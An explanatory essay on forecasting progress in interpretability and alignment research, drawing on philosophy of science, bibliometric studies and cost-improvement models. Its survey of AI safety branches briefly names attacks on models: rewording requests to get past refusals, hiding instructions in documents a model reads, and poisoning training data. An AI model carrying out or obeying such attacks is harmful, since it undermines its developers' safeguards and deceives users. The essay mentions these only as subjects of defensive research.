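# Predicting progress in interpretability and alignment research

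## What it means for a research field to advance, and to do so predictably

Forecasting research progress means estimating what a field will be able to do by a given date, and how far to trust that estimate. Such forecasts are useful in artificial intelligence (AI) because companies keep building more capable systems, and some of the research on making them safe may not be ready when people need it. A much smaller group of researchers works on AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) treats AI safety as technical work meant to keep future systems from having large unintended harmful effects. Much of this work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Interpretability, often counted as a branch of alignment, is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, whose millions or billions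 of internal numbers are set by a training process rather than by a programmer.

Philosophers of science disagree about what it means for a field to advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress*, Karl Popper held that successive theories may approach the truth, while Thomas Kuhn measured progress by how well theories solve problems. A theory can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Ptolemy wrongly put the Earth at the centre of the universe, but astronomers used his methods for centuries to predict the positions of the planets. Kuhn's measure is easier for a forecaster to use, because people can count solved problems but can't measure how far a theory is from a truth they don't yet know.

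### Four senses of maturity

Someone who calls a field "mature" may mean any of four things.

When funders ask whether a field is advancing, they often have its survival in mind. Ben Snodin, who studied the growth of ten technology fields with Megan Kinniment, calls a field self-sustaining when it can attract the money and expertise it needs without depending on a particular small group of people or funders. He looks for steady funding from varied sources, many research groups that keep applying for it, and a clear identity, meaning that researchers share goals and basic knowledge and agree on the main problems. In his view, quantum computing was not yet self-sustaining in 1993, when there was a little theoretical work, apparently funded by physics institutes and other backers of basic science. Then Peter Shor published his algorithm, which showed that a quantum computer could factor large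 numbers quickly and so break widely used codes. By 1996 parts of the US government were organising workshops and calling for research proposals, and Snodin considers the field self-sustaining by then, even though experimenters had only recently built a first quantum logic gate and a useful quantum computer was still far off.

Historians of science are more likely to equate a field's advance with agreement among its researchers. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used "paradigm" for a scientific achievement striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* and Franklin's work on electricity are examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that the achievement then serves as a model. It suggests new puzzles and ways to approach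 them, and researchers judge new solutions against it. Kuhn called the resulting work normal science. It resembles solving a crossword, because the solver has good reason to expect an answer and mostly needs skill to find it.

A field without such a model is "pre-paradigmatic". Before Newton, one school of optics took light to be particles that bodies give off, another took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it partly by something the eye sends out. Each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and wrote as much against the other schools as about light. Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century was similarly divided. Some researchers started from attraction and put off studying conduction for as long as they could. Others started from conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid, but then had trouble explaining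 attraction and repulsion. When nobody agrees on what matters, all facts look about equally relevant and people overlook important ones. For example, chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, but Kuhn notes that early accounts of electricity almost never mention this, because the effect looked mechanical.

Pre-paradigmatic researchers still make discoveries, but they spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals, and little of their work accumulates across schools.

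In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn revised his view and held that the rival schools in an immature field also have paradigms, but that the kind of paradigm changes as the field matures. The later kind identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a really clever practitioner will succeed. If able people can count on solving the puzzles they choose, a field's output should depend largely on how many able people it has, which forecasters can count. They can't use that count to predict a scientific revolution, in which researchers replace the paradigm itself.

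He also stressed that a paradigm belongs first to a group of practitioners and only then to a subject. Whether a field counts as having a paradigm therefore depends on which group one considers. This is one source of the disagreement between Daniel Tan and Lee Sharkey about interpretability. Tan argued in *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) that the field still lacks one. Sharkey replied to the general complaint in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that the field inherited one from neuroscience.

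Maturity can also mean that a field makes accurate predictions. *What Makes a Mature Science* (2025), by the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold, argues that a mature science must describe entities, their properties, and the rules by which they interact, precisely enough to imply specific consequences. A chemist who knows what a cannonball is made of can predict what sulphuric acid will do to it. Philo of Byzantium, in the third century BC, explained fire by atoms of fire, which implies nothing specific. The bloggers place psychology closer to Philo than to the chemist, because explaining a recruit's success in the Marines by "grit" only gives the success another name.

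Their test requires more than accurate prediction, because Ptolemaic astronomers predicted the positions of the planets well with a wrong model of the heavens. Accuracy is enough for most planning. In interpretability, accuracy would mean that a researcher who has studied the inside of a network can predict how it will behave on an input nobody has tried.

In the last and plainest sense, a field advances when some measured quantity keeps improving, such as an error rate, a cost, or a score on a fixed test. Engineers and investors like this sense because anyone can plot the number and draw a trend line through it. But somebody had to choose the number, and it may be only loosely connected to what people want from the field. Some fields have no such number.

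These four kinds of maturity are largely independent, as an invented example shows. Suppose four governments and a dozen honey companies fund a science of winter deaths in beehives, so it would survive the loss of any one of them, and its sensors get 10% cheaper every year. Half of its researchers treat the deaths as a disease and half as starvation, neither half accepts the other's experiments, and nobody can tell in October which hives will be dead by March. This field has secure funding and steadily improving sensor prices, but it lacks a shared framework and can't predict what it studies. A retired beekeeper with one patron and a private notebook might identify nine in ten of the doomed hives, but his work will end when the patron loses interest.

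### Speed and predictability

A field's speed is how much it advances per year or per unit of effort. Its predictability is how narrow and accurate a forecast of that advance can be. A forecast needs to be both narrow and accurate to be useful. For most open problems, predicting a solution "some time in the next two centuries" is probably right but too broad to help.

People easily confuse how fast a field advances with how predictably it advances, and a slow field can look unpredictable. Two made-up fields, each scored out of 100 on an agreed test, can illustrate the difference.

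| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 20 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 27 | 29 | 32 |
| Field B | 20 | 21 | 21 | 46 | 48 | 48 | 80 |

Field A gains 12 points in six years, or 2 a year. Field B gains 60, or 10 a year, so it advances five times as fast. A forecaster predicts each year's score by adding the average yearly gain so far to the previous year's score. From year 2 to year 6, these forecasts are off by an average of about 0.6 points a year in field A and about 13 in field B.

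A fast field can be expected to produce bigger misses, so it is fairer to compare each miss with the field's own pace. By that measure, the typical miss is still larger in field B, at more than a whole normal year's gain, compared with a little over a quarter of a year's gain in field A. A planner using the rule would be most clearly misled at the end of year 2, when it predicts that field B will take another 48 years to reach a score of 45. The field passes that score the next year.

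Progress can also be fast and predictable, as it would be in a field that gained exactly 10 points every year, or slow and unpredictable, as it would be in one that stood still for thirty years and then moved by 5 points.

Predictability also depends on who is forecasting and what they know. Suppose field B jumped in year 3 because a new instrument came into service, and its builders had published the delivery date. Someone who had read the announcement could have predicted the jump, although nothing in the earlier scores suggested it. So a series may be erratic only to someone who has no other information. It is a separate question whether better information would help in a particular field or whether the uncertainty lies in the subject itself.

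### The branches of AI safety research

Reviewers divide AI safety research in different ways, and a single project often belongs under two headings. Six branches cover most of it.

Interpretability researchers study the insides of trained neural networks. Those who call their work "mechanistic" try to reverse-engineer the computations a network performs. A typical finding is that some component helps represent a recognisable thing, such as the "Donald Trump neuron" described in one well-known paper. The finding is stronger if altering the component also changes the network's behaviour in the expected way.

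Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do. They include red-teaming, in which people try to bring out bad behaviour. They produce measurements, such as how often a model completes a dangerous task, or documented cases of behaviour that developers did not know about.

Robustness research studies models under attack. An attacker may word a request to get around a model's refusals, hide instructions in a document the model will read, or plant harmful examples in its training data. Its results are attacks that work and defences that lower the success rate of known attacks.

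Scalable oversight deals with work that people cannot easily check. In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a less capable judge. A result about debate may be a proof that honest argument wins under stated assumptions, or an experiment in which judges reach the right answer more often with debate than without it.

Training-based alignment tries to shape behaviour directly by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others. Arb Research calls the mainstream approach "iterative alignment" and reports that the teams who refine models after their initial training do this work at most AI companies. A result consists of a training method and a comparison of the model before and after it, showing, for example, that the model deceives users less often after the training.

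Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how intelligent agents reason and decide, including agents that are part of the world they reason about. Its results are definitions and theorems, and sometimes proofs that no agent could have a certain desirable property. Other mathematicians can check the proofs, but people must argue, mainly without experiments, about whether the definitions capture anything about real AI systems. This makes agent foundations the most conceptual of the six branches, since the other five rely more on experiment.

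The branches produce such different things that they cannot all mature in the same sense. Work on evaluations and robustness naturally produces numbers. Agent foundations produces little that can be plotted, so it could make a great advance in a year when no metric improved. A claim that one branch is ahead of another is therefore unclear unless it specifies the sense of maturity.

### Why the order matters

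People have to commit money, staff and time before they know which branch of the field will produce results. A new researcher needs years of training, and a team that spends two years on one tool can't spend them on another. There may also be something like a deadline, because a safety method loses much of its value if it matures after the systems it is meant to make safe. Arb Research lists when leaders of AI companies expect to fully automate AI research and development. Those who gave dates for this put it between mid-2027 and 2035, though they may be wrong.

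The branches also depend on one another. If training methods improve faster than evaluations, developers will have models that appear well behaved but no good way to check whether they are. If interpretability came first, its tools could help with that check. Snodin gives this kind of reasoning as one motive for studying how fields grow, since someone who understands that growth can try to speed up some technologies relative to others, a strategy known as differential technological development. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, also studied how fields grow, reviewing past cases in which donors tried to enlarge a small, young field of research or advocacy.

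Staffing is very uneven across alignment research areas. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time workers, loosely counted, do iterative alignment, and that between 10 and 50 work on unlearning (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model). Ten more people would barely change the size of the first group and would double the second if it has only 10, but we can't tell from headcount alone where they would achieve more.

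Forecasting how fields will rank is harder than forecasting a single field, as the two invented fields above show. Suppose a funder at the end of year 2 can back only one of them and needs it to score 45 by year 6. Field A leads by 24 to 21 and has been growing four times as fast. If each field keeps its average growth rate so far, A will score 32 and B will score 23 in year 6. A does score exactly 32, but B reaches 80, so a funder who trusted the forecast ranking has backed the field that misses the target.

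## Complexity of the subject as an explanation of speed

An old explanation of why some fields advance before others is that their subjects are simpler. An astronomer can predict where Mars will be by treating it as a point pulled by a few other points. An economist has to predict the behavior of millions of people who react to one another, and sometimes to the economist's own forecasts.

The French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857) used this idea to rank the sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Auguste Comte* describes him as the first philosopher of science in the modern sense. He believed that every branch of knowledge eventually reaches a "positive" stage, in which people explain events by observed regularities rather than by gods or hidden essences. As *Hierarchy of the Sciences* quotes him, a branch reaches this stage early "in proportion to its generality, simplicity, and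 independence of other departments". In *Positive Philosophy*, he put astronomy first, then physics, chemistry, physiology and sociology.

Comte's sentence contains more than one explanation. Simplicity and generality are features of a science's subject, but independence is about how much the science relies on other sciences. Explaining digestion requires chemistry, so physiology would have come after chemistry even if digestion were simple. Both explanations predict the same order for his five sciences, so we can't use that order to decide which is right.

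The ranking is also about when sciences mature, not how fast they advance. People had recorded the positions of the planets for thousands of years before anyone called himself a sociologist. Sociology could have matured late because it advanced slowly or because it started late.

### Tests of the hierarchy

Modern researchers have mostly tested a related idea, the "hardness" of a science. In a hard science, researchers share enough theory and method for evidence to settle most disputes, while in a soft one, prestige, politics and taste have more influence on what people believe. Kuhn made a similar distinction between fields with a shared paradigm and fields without one. If Comte was right, sciences should get softer as their subjects get more complex.

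Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, reasoned that researchers in soft fields have more freedom in how they collect and interpret data, so they should find what they expected more often. He searched more than 10,000 journals for papers that used the phrase "test the hypothesis" or a variant of it, then checked whether 2,434 such papers, from 20 disciplines, reported at least partial support for their hypothesis. The share that did was 70.2% in space science and 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. After he corrected for the difference between pure and applied fields and for papers that tested several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were 2.3 times higher in the social sciences than in the physical sciences, with biology in between.

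The figure of 2.3 is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that a positive result is 2.3 times as likely. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. For a paper that tests a single hypothesis in a pure discipline, Fanelli's fitted coefficients imply about a 79% chance of a positive result in the physical sciences and about an 89% chance in the social sciences. A positive result is therefore only about 1.13 times as likely in the social sciences, although its odds are more than twice as high.

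The order had exceptions. In applied disciplines the physical, biological and social sciences hardly differed, and materials science came close to psychology. A paper's discipline explained at most about 5% of the variation in results. Fanelli also classified the papers himself while knowing which field each came from, though an assistant who scored 20 of them agreed with him on 18. He also raises the possibility that psychologists test hypotheses they already have good reason to believe, or that astronomers tend to write "test the hypothesis" when the answer is no and sociologists when it is yes. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* compared how the ratio of positive to negative results had changed over time in different sciences and found no support for the hierarchy. The ratio rose faster in the social sciences than in the physical sciences for one search phrase,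 but fell faster for another.

Agreement among researchers is closer to what people mean by hardness. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, looked for signs of it in 28,893 papers from 12 disciplines. All the papers came out at the start of 2012, so their authors had little chance to copy references from one another. Researchers who share a background should need fewer pages to justify their work, cite fewer books, and cite the same recent papers as their colleagues. On nearly all of these measures, biology fell between the physical and the social sciences, and molecular biology looked harder than ecology or zoology. This gradual change fits Comte's ranking better than a divide between natural and social science, which would have made biology look like physics.

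Fanelli and Glänzel think the best available explanation is that complex subjects make agreement harder to reach. They had no direct measure of complexity, so they assumed it increases from matter to organisms to societies. That is reasonable for such broad groups, but they say nobody can yet rank individual disciplines by complexity, let alone subfields.

Earlier researchers had tried other signs of hardness, including the space journals give to graphs, how often lecturers pause, and how many publications a scientist loses by taking a year off. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined measures of this kind into a composite ranking. Work in this tradition places psychology between biology and sociology. A composite depends less on the quirks of any one measure, but a ranking has no units, so a forecaster who knows that chemistry ranks above biology can't tell from this whether chemistry advances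 slightly faster, ten times faster, or no faster at all.

One of Fanelli and Glänzel's measures, Price's index, comes close to measuring speed. It is the share of a paper's references that are less than five years old. In a field that settles questions quickly and builds on the answers, researchers should cite mostly recent work. The index declined from the harder to the softer sciences, but Fanelli and Glänzel were surprised to find it among the weakest predictors of a discipline's place in the hierarchy.

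In 1983, the sociologist Stephen Cole interpreted the pattern differently. According to Fanelli and Glänzel, he accepted that physics has a larger "core" of settled textbook knowledge, but argued that physicists disagree about new work as much as sociologists do. His evidence included how much reviewers agreed on grant applications. If Cole is right, the hierarchy mainly describes how much knowledge fields have accumulated, which could come from fast progress or from slow progress over a long time.

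Fanelli later tried to quantify how much a field explains, in *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*. His estimates roughly follow Comte's order, but most rest on individual cases, and he calls the result "merely suggestive".

### Gros's complexity barrier

The physicist Claudius Gros studied progress more directly, by comparing it with the resources spent on it. Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, uses the relation

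progress ∝ (resources)^α.

If α is 1, doubling the resources doubles the progress. If α is below 1, returns diminish. Gros argues that α drops rapidly towards zero as a task becomes more complex, and he calls this the complexity barrier.

His better example is weather forecasting. Computing power doubled about every 18 months over the period he studied, while the error in the German weather service's forecasts halved about every 10 years for one-day forecasts and about every 40 years for seven-day forecasts. Halving the error therefore took about 100 times as much computing power one day ahead and about 100 million times as much seven days ahead. The values of α are 0.15 and 0.0375, respectively.

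This is a cleaner comparison than physics against sociology because the weather service, the computers and the atmosphere are the same in both cases, and only the length of the forecast differs. But better models and more measurements also improved the forecasts, so computing power alone probably achieved less than these exponents suggest. The longer forecast is harder because small errors in the starting measurements grow every day, and other complex subjects may not share that problem.

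Gros's second example is life expectancy. The record for women, meaning the average in whichever country leads that year, rose by about 2.4 years per decade for some 170 years. Health spending grew roughly exponentially for at least half a century. When steady gains need exponential spending, α is effectively zero. Progress per year stayed constant while progress per dollar fell, so whether the field is slowing down depends on which of the two is measured. The yearly gains were also very predictable, although experts repeatedly forecast that they would stop at some biological limit. By 2012, life expectancy had passed every such limit.

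Gros doesn't think the barrier is absolute, since progress continues as long as resources keep increasing. He also advises funders to support many small projects instead of a few large ones, because diminishing returns make the first dollar in each project the most productive. With α at 0.15, splitting a budget equally between two projects would yield about 1.8 times as much total progress as spending it all on one. This holds only if the projects' results add up, whereas two half-sized weather services forecasting the same weather would mostly duplicate each other's work.

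Gros inferred from the poor returns on health spending that ageing is very complex, and had no separate measure of its complexity, so he can't use that complexity to explain the poor returns. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (Shiltsev, 2011) openly defines a system's complexity by its rate of progress, as the number of years its performance takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. By this definition fusion reactors, at 2.4 years, were less complex than computer chips, at 2.7 years. The complexity of the Tevatron, an American particle collider, was 0.7 years when it started a new run in 2001, 2.0 years between 2002 and 2007, and 8.6 years after that. It is hard to believe that one machine became twelve times as complex in under a decade. Shiltsev himself says that progress slows when teams run out of ideas or resources, and he accepts that his number also reflects funding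 and how much society cares about the problem. Such a number is useful for describing speed but, like the Marine's "grit", doesn't explain it.

### A model of parts that depend on one another

Complexity can explain the speed of progress only if it is measured independently of that speed. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) proposes such a measure for manufactured products.

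They treat a product, or the process of making it, as n parts. Each part has a cost, and the cost of the whole is the sum. A part can be a step such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Changing one part often forces changes in others. In the simplest version of the model, every change affects d parts, namely the one that someone set out to change and d − 1 others. Improvement consists of repeating these steps:

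1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the d parts that a change to it would affect. These are its cluster.
3. Draw a new random cost for every part in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the cluster's old sum. Otherwise keep all the old ones.

The case of a single part, which John Muth had worked out earlier, shows why progress slows down even without any links. Suppose the part starts with a cost of 1 and each attempt draws a new cost evenly from between 0 and 1. After t attempts, the cost is simply the lowest of t random draws. The lowest draw is above some value x only if all t draws are, which has probability (1 − x)^t. The average lowest draw is the area under that curve:

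c(t) = ∫₀¹ (1 − x)^t dx = 1/(1 + t).

This can also be derived without calculus by treating the t draws as random points on a line from 0 to 1. The points cut the line into t + 1 gaps with the same average length, and the lowest draw is the length of the first gap. The expected cost is therefore 1/(t + 1), which is 1/2 after one attempt, 1/10 after 9 and 1/100 after 99. When the cost is c, the next draw is lower with probability c, so improvements become rarer as the cost falls, but each one still halves the cost on average.

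Links between parts make successes much rarer. Suppose every part has already reached a cost of 0.1. A part that can change independently improves with probability 1 in 10. If three parts have to change together, their newly drawn costs must add up to less than 0.3, which has a probability of about 1 in 222. For ten parts, the new costs must add up to less than 1, which has a probability of about 1 in 3.6 million.

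Real parts also differ in how hard they are to improve on their own. McNerney and colleagues capture this with γ (gamma). When costs are low, the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ. If γ is 1, halving the current cost halves the chance of beating it, and if γ is 2, halving the cost cuts that chance to a quarter. For a cluster of d parts, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd), and the average gain from a success is proportional to c. Multiplying the two gives the rate of progress, where K is a constant:

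dc/dt ≈ −K c^(γd + 1).

Solving this shows that after many attempts the cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)). When some parts have more links than others, McNerney and colleagues replace d with d*, the design complexity, which is roughly the number of parts that must change together at the product's worst bottleneck. The general exponent is therefore 1/(γd*), and a larger d* means slower progress. With γ at 1:

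| Design complexity d* | Total attempts needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost each time the attempts double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 50% |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 21% |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many | 7% |

The middle row looks like industrial data. McNerney and colleagues report that a typical product gets about 20% cheaper each time its cumulative production doubles. But a single unlinked part with a γ of 3 would produce the same curve, so we can't tell from costs alone whether the product has many links or its parts are hard to improve.

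The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of parts, n. A product with ten thousand parts has a longer slow phase at the start than a product with ten, but if the two have the same γ and d*, they eventually improve at the same rate. In this model, a product's complexity in the long run depends much more on the links between its parts than on the number of parts alone.

### Slow progress and erratic progress

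A part can improve when someone chooses to change it or another part that affects it. Suppose changing an engine affects four parts, including the engine, while changing the fuel pump affects only the pump and the engine. The engine is easiest to improve through the pump, because only two parts have to change together, so the engine scores 2. Without that route, it would score 4. The design complexity d* is the highest score of any part in the product, and the parts with that score are the bottlenecks. As the other parts get cheaper, the bottlenecks make up a growing share of the remaining cost.

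McNerney and colleagues simulated products with seven parts, running each design 50,000 times. In one design, four parts shared the highest score of 2. The cost fell fairly smoothly because luck with one of these parts averaged out against luck with the others. In a second design, one part scored 4 and the next worst scored 2. The part that scored 4 came to dominate the cost, which barely changed for long stretches and then dropped sharply after a rare success. Runs of this design diverged widely, depending only on when the lucky attempts came.

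The long-run speed of improvement therefore depends on how severe the worst bottleneck is, and its steadiness depends on how many parts share that bottleneck. A product in which every part scored 4 would improve as slowly in the long run as the second design, but much more steadily, so it would be easier to forecast.

A field with a single bottleneck would progress in stalls and sudden jumps, like the invented field B. During a stall, a forecaster who had only the scores couldn't tell whether the field was stuck for good. A forecaster who knew what the bottleneck was still couldn't predict when the next jump would come, but would know which experiments to watch.

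For several years nobody tested the model's main prediction on real products, partly because engineers have mapped the links between parts for only a few products. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, used patents as a substitute for these maps. They read patents closely to find words that inventors use when one part interferes with another, such as "prevent" and "undesirable". They then counted six such words in the patents of 27 technologies, which had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between improvement rates and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so this measure accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates.

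This is moderate support from a crude measure. Inventors also use these words for other reasons. For example, Basnet and Magee cite a patent that calls slow scanning a "problem", which has nothing to do with links between parts. Causation could also partly run the other way, if inventors in a stagnant field write more about what is wrong with existing products. But a crude count should usually weaken a correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger.

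There is also a physical reason to expect the effect. Basnet and Magee describe the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with high-power machines. The signals in a chip carry so little power that designers can waste some of it to keep one component from disturbing the next. In a high-power machine, components must match each other to pass power on efficiently, and they produce side effects that designers must control. Some technologies therefore need more links between components than others, regardless of their engineers' skill.

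McNerney and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their model. The inventors in it try things at random and learn nothing from failure, whereas a competent engineer should do better. The links between parts never change, although real engineers often make progress by redesigning a product to have fewer links. The value of d* also depends on how finely someone divides the product into parts.

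### Neural networks and the value of access

Whether a neural network counts as a complex subject depends on the definition. Fanelli and Glänzel's criteria for complexity include the number and variety of a system's elements, the number of interactions between them, and how poorly the system is isolated from its surroundings. A large language model has many billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and they interact in nonlinear ways. But it contains only a few kinds of unit, and researchers can run it in complete isolation. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Researchers therefore have no plan of the parts to consult.

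Researchers can, however, examine an artificial network far more thoroughly than neuroscientists can examine a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) describes the differences. Neuroscientists can record from a limited number of neurons for a limited time, and the recordings are noisy. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network on millions of inputs and get the same values when they repeat the measurement. They can also read the strength of every connection from a file, whereas neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect, and even a complete map would not give them the connection strengths.

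Researchers can also intervene in a network. Olah cites work in which switching off certain neurons removed trees and windows from generated images, and other work that blinded a game-playing agent to one particular enemy but left its other abilities intact. Researchers can adjust an input step by step until it excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, which helps show whether the neuron responds to a whole dog's head or only to an ear. People at different institutions can also study exactly the same network, whereas neuroscientists in different laboratories can't study the same neuron for years. Olah and his colleagues, for example, all knew one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 as the car detector.

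Some of these advantages have weakened. Olah could write about studying every neuron in InceptionV1's early layers because there were only about a thousand of them, but a current language model has too many for anyone to study by hand. Companies also keep the parameters of many of their strongest models private, so outsiders have full access mainly to models with published parameters.

Fanelli and Glänzel attribute the difficulty of complex subjects largely to poor access. As subjects become more complex, researchers find it harder to isolate what they study, and practical and ethical limits force them to observe rather than experiment. Replication becomes rarer and less likely to succeed. Very few of these obstacles apply to a neural network. Complexity and poor access usually occur together in the older sciences, so the historical ranking of those sciences can't show how fast people will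 come to understand a subject that is complex but completely accessible.

Astronomy was the first science in Comte's order even though astronomers could not experiment on the planets. A simple enough subject can therefore make up for a lack of experimental access. Interpretability researchers instead need their access to models to make up for the models' complexity.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He is answering sceptics who think that accurate explanations become more complex as the systems they explain do, until the explanations are useless. Both sides could be partly right, because access to a network makes an explanation easier to check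 but doesn't shorten it.

The most direct evidence about access comes from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the 3,510-transistor processor from an early Atari games console. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and a simulation that gave the state of every transistor at every moment. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Each of these does something simple, such as helping to add two numbers, that the game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Another analysis sorted the transistors into several types by their connections,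 although physically there is only one type. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real patterns in the data but came nowhere near explaining how the chip works.

The chip is tiny compared with any modern network, so the failure of neuroscientists' methods to explain it is strong evidence against the idea that access is enough. It is weaker evidence that access doesn't help, because Jonas and Kording deliberately limited themselves to three games, as neuroscientists can't make a brain do just one thing. They say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers don't face this limit, since they can choose any input. The neuroscientists' methods also produced plenty of data without identifying the right units to describe it in. Electrical engineers understand the chip completely because they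 know to look for registers and adders instead of individual transistors.

McNerney's model offers a way to estimate how much access offsets complexity. Access lets researchers make more attempts in the same time, but it doesn't reduce the number of parts that must change together (d*). If access allows a thousand times as many attempts and γ is 1, the remaining cost falls to a thousandth of what it would otherwise have been when d* is 1, to a tenth when d* is 3, and only to about a half when d* is 10. On this reasoning, access offsets complexity almost completely when the parts are nearly independent, but hardly at all when they are tightly linked.

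Interpretability researchers already put much of their effort into finding independent parts. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on mechanistic interpretability, argues that researchers must somehow split a network's internal activity into pieces they can understand separately. Programmers usually have such pieces already, because most bytes in a computer's memory stand for one thing. If researchers could find similar pieces in a network, they could explain them one at a time, much as an engineer improves a design faster by removing links between its parts.

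The analogy is weak in several places. McNerney and colleagues' model requires a measure that can be added up across parts, as costs can. Understanding may not add up this way, since a researcher who can explain nine-tenths of a network's components may still fail to predict what the network will do. The model also requires a reliable test of whether an attempt succeeded. A factory can compare costs, but interpretability researchers have no agreed way to score explanations, so they may keep a worse one because it looks convincing.

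It's also unclear what would count as a part in interpretability research. An engineer improves a product by changing its parts, but an interpretability researcher who alters a network is usually trying to improve an explanation of it. So the parts in the model would have to be pieces of that explanation, or of the methods behind it, and nobody has counted how many of those pieces must change together. We can't infer much about that number from the network's billions of parameters, just as we can't infer much about d* from n.

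The model's least realistic assumption is probably that attempts are random. Researchers learn from failed attempts, so they should progress faster than the model implies. They also don't have to work on whichever part comes up next, and can set aside the worst bottleneck to work on an easier question.

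## Tractability: choosing questions and facing problems of unknown difficulty

Researchers who can drop a hard question for an easier one should have more successes to show, even if their subject is, on average, as hard to predict as anyone else's. In *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Orona Avakian offer this as part of the reason astronomers can predict a comet's position months ahead while political scientists often get elections wrong.

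### Judging a field by its best success

In their model, a discipline is a set of prediction tasks, such as forecasting a comet's path, a drug's effect or the result of an election. Each task t has a hardness H(t), and a lower number means that people predict it better. The model assumes that people judge a discipline D by its most impressive success, so its apparent hardness is that of its easiest task:

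H(D) = the lowest H(t) among the tasks in D.

Proposition 1 compares two disciplines, D₁ and D₂, whose tasks draw their hardness independently from the same distribution. If D₁ has fewer tasks than D₂, then

E[H(D₁)] > E[H(D₂)],

where E stands for the expected value. The discipline with fewer tasks looks harder on average. The only other condition is that hardness must vary between tasks, since a choice among equally hard tasks is worth nothing. The result holds because every extra task is another chance of finding an easy one.

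If difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected difficulty of the easiest of n tasks is 1/(n + 1), like the cost of Muth's single part after n attempts. It is 0.2 for a field with 4 tasks and 0.01 for one with 99, although the average task has a difficulty of 0.5 in both. The easiest of all 103 tasks belongs to the larger field about 96% of the time, so someone who compared only each field's greatest success would usually conclude that the larger field's subject was easier.

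Herrmann and colleagues guess that the result would still hold if people judged a discipline by its five best predictions instead of its single best, but not necessarily if they judged it by its average prediction. They also point out that a discipline can have more tasks because its domain is larger or because its researchers have been exploring for longer. On this account, astronomy's head start of several thousand years would make it look easier than sociology, regardless of how complex planets and societies are.

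The model leaves out the resources needed to attempt each task. A field that spreads a fixed budget over 99 tasks instead of 4 has about 1/25 as much for each, so it gains much less unless its researchers can tell early which tasks are easy.

The "rigid demands" hypothesis applies Proposition 1 to real disciplines. A physicist who can't predict the motion of single gas particles can instead study temperature, pressure and volume, which obey simple laws. An education researcher whose funders want to know whether a programme will raise children's future earnings can't swap that question for an easier one. Economists similarly have to study inflation and recessions, because governments and central banks need forecasts of them.

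The "fruit in the hand" hypothesis is about tasks that people can do before any science begins. If someone in a room of quietly working philosophers screams and smashes a glass against the wall, anyone can predict that the others will look up in alarm. This prediction is more accurate than many scientific ones, but nobody credits psychology for it. Evolution and upbringing have already solved the easy tasks in human behaviour, so the human sciences get credit only for the hard ones. Suppose everyday intuition already handles the ten easiest tasks in the example with 99 tasks. The easiest remaining task then has an expected hardness of 0.11 instead of 0.01, although the discipline has lost only about a tenth of its tasks.

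Impressive tasks can also be simpler than unimpressive ones. An astronomer needs seven numbers for each body in space to predict its motion (three for position, three for velocity and one for mass). Most people recognise faces without effort, but neural networks needed many millions of parameters before they could do it.

### How much this explains

Herrmann and colleagues put the chance that their two hypotheses together explain more than 1% of the variation between disciplines at about 50%, and the chance that they explain more than half of it at well under 1%. They expect that tasks in the human sciences really are harder on average, for the usual reasons.

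Readers of the essay objected even to this modest claim. One couldn't think of any prediction that physicists had once tried to make, still couldn't make and no longer cared about. Herrmann and colleagues replied with a list of physical questions that remain open, such as how to achieve nuclear fusion at room temperature, and argued that physicists have abandoned far more questions that nobody remembers. If one researcher has ten years to make progress on cancer, and a colleague has ten years to make progress on any disease, we should expect the colleague to make more progress.

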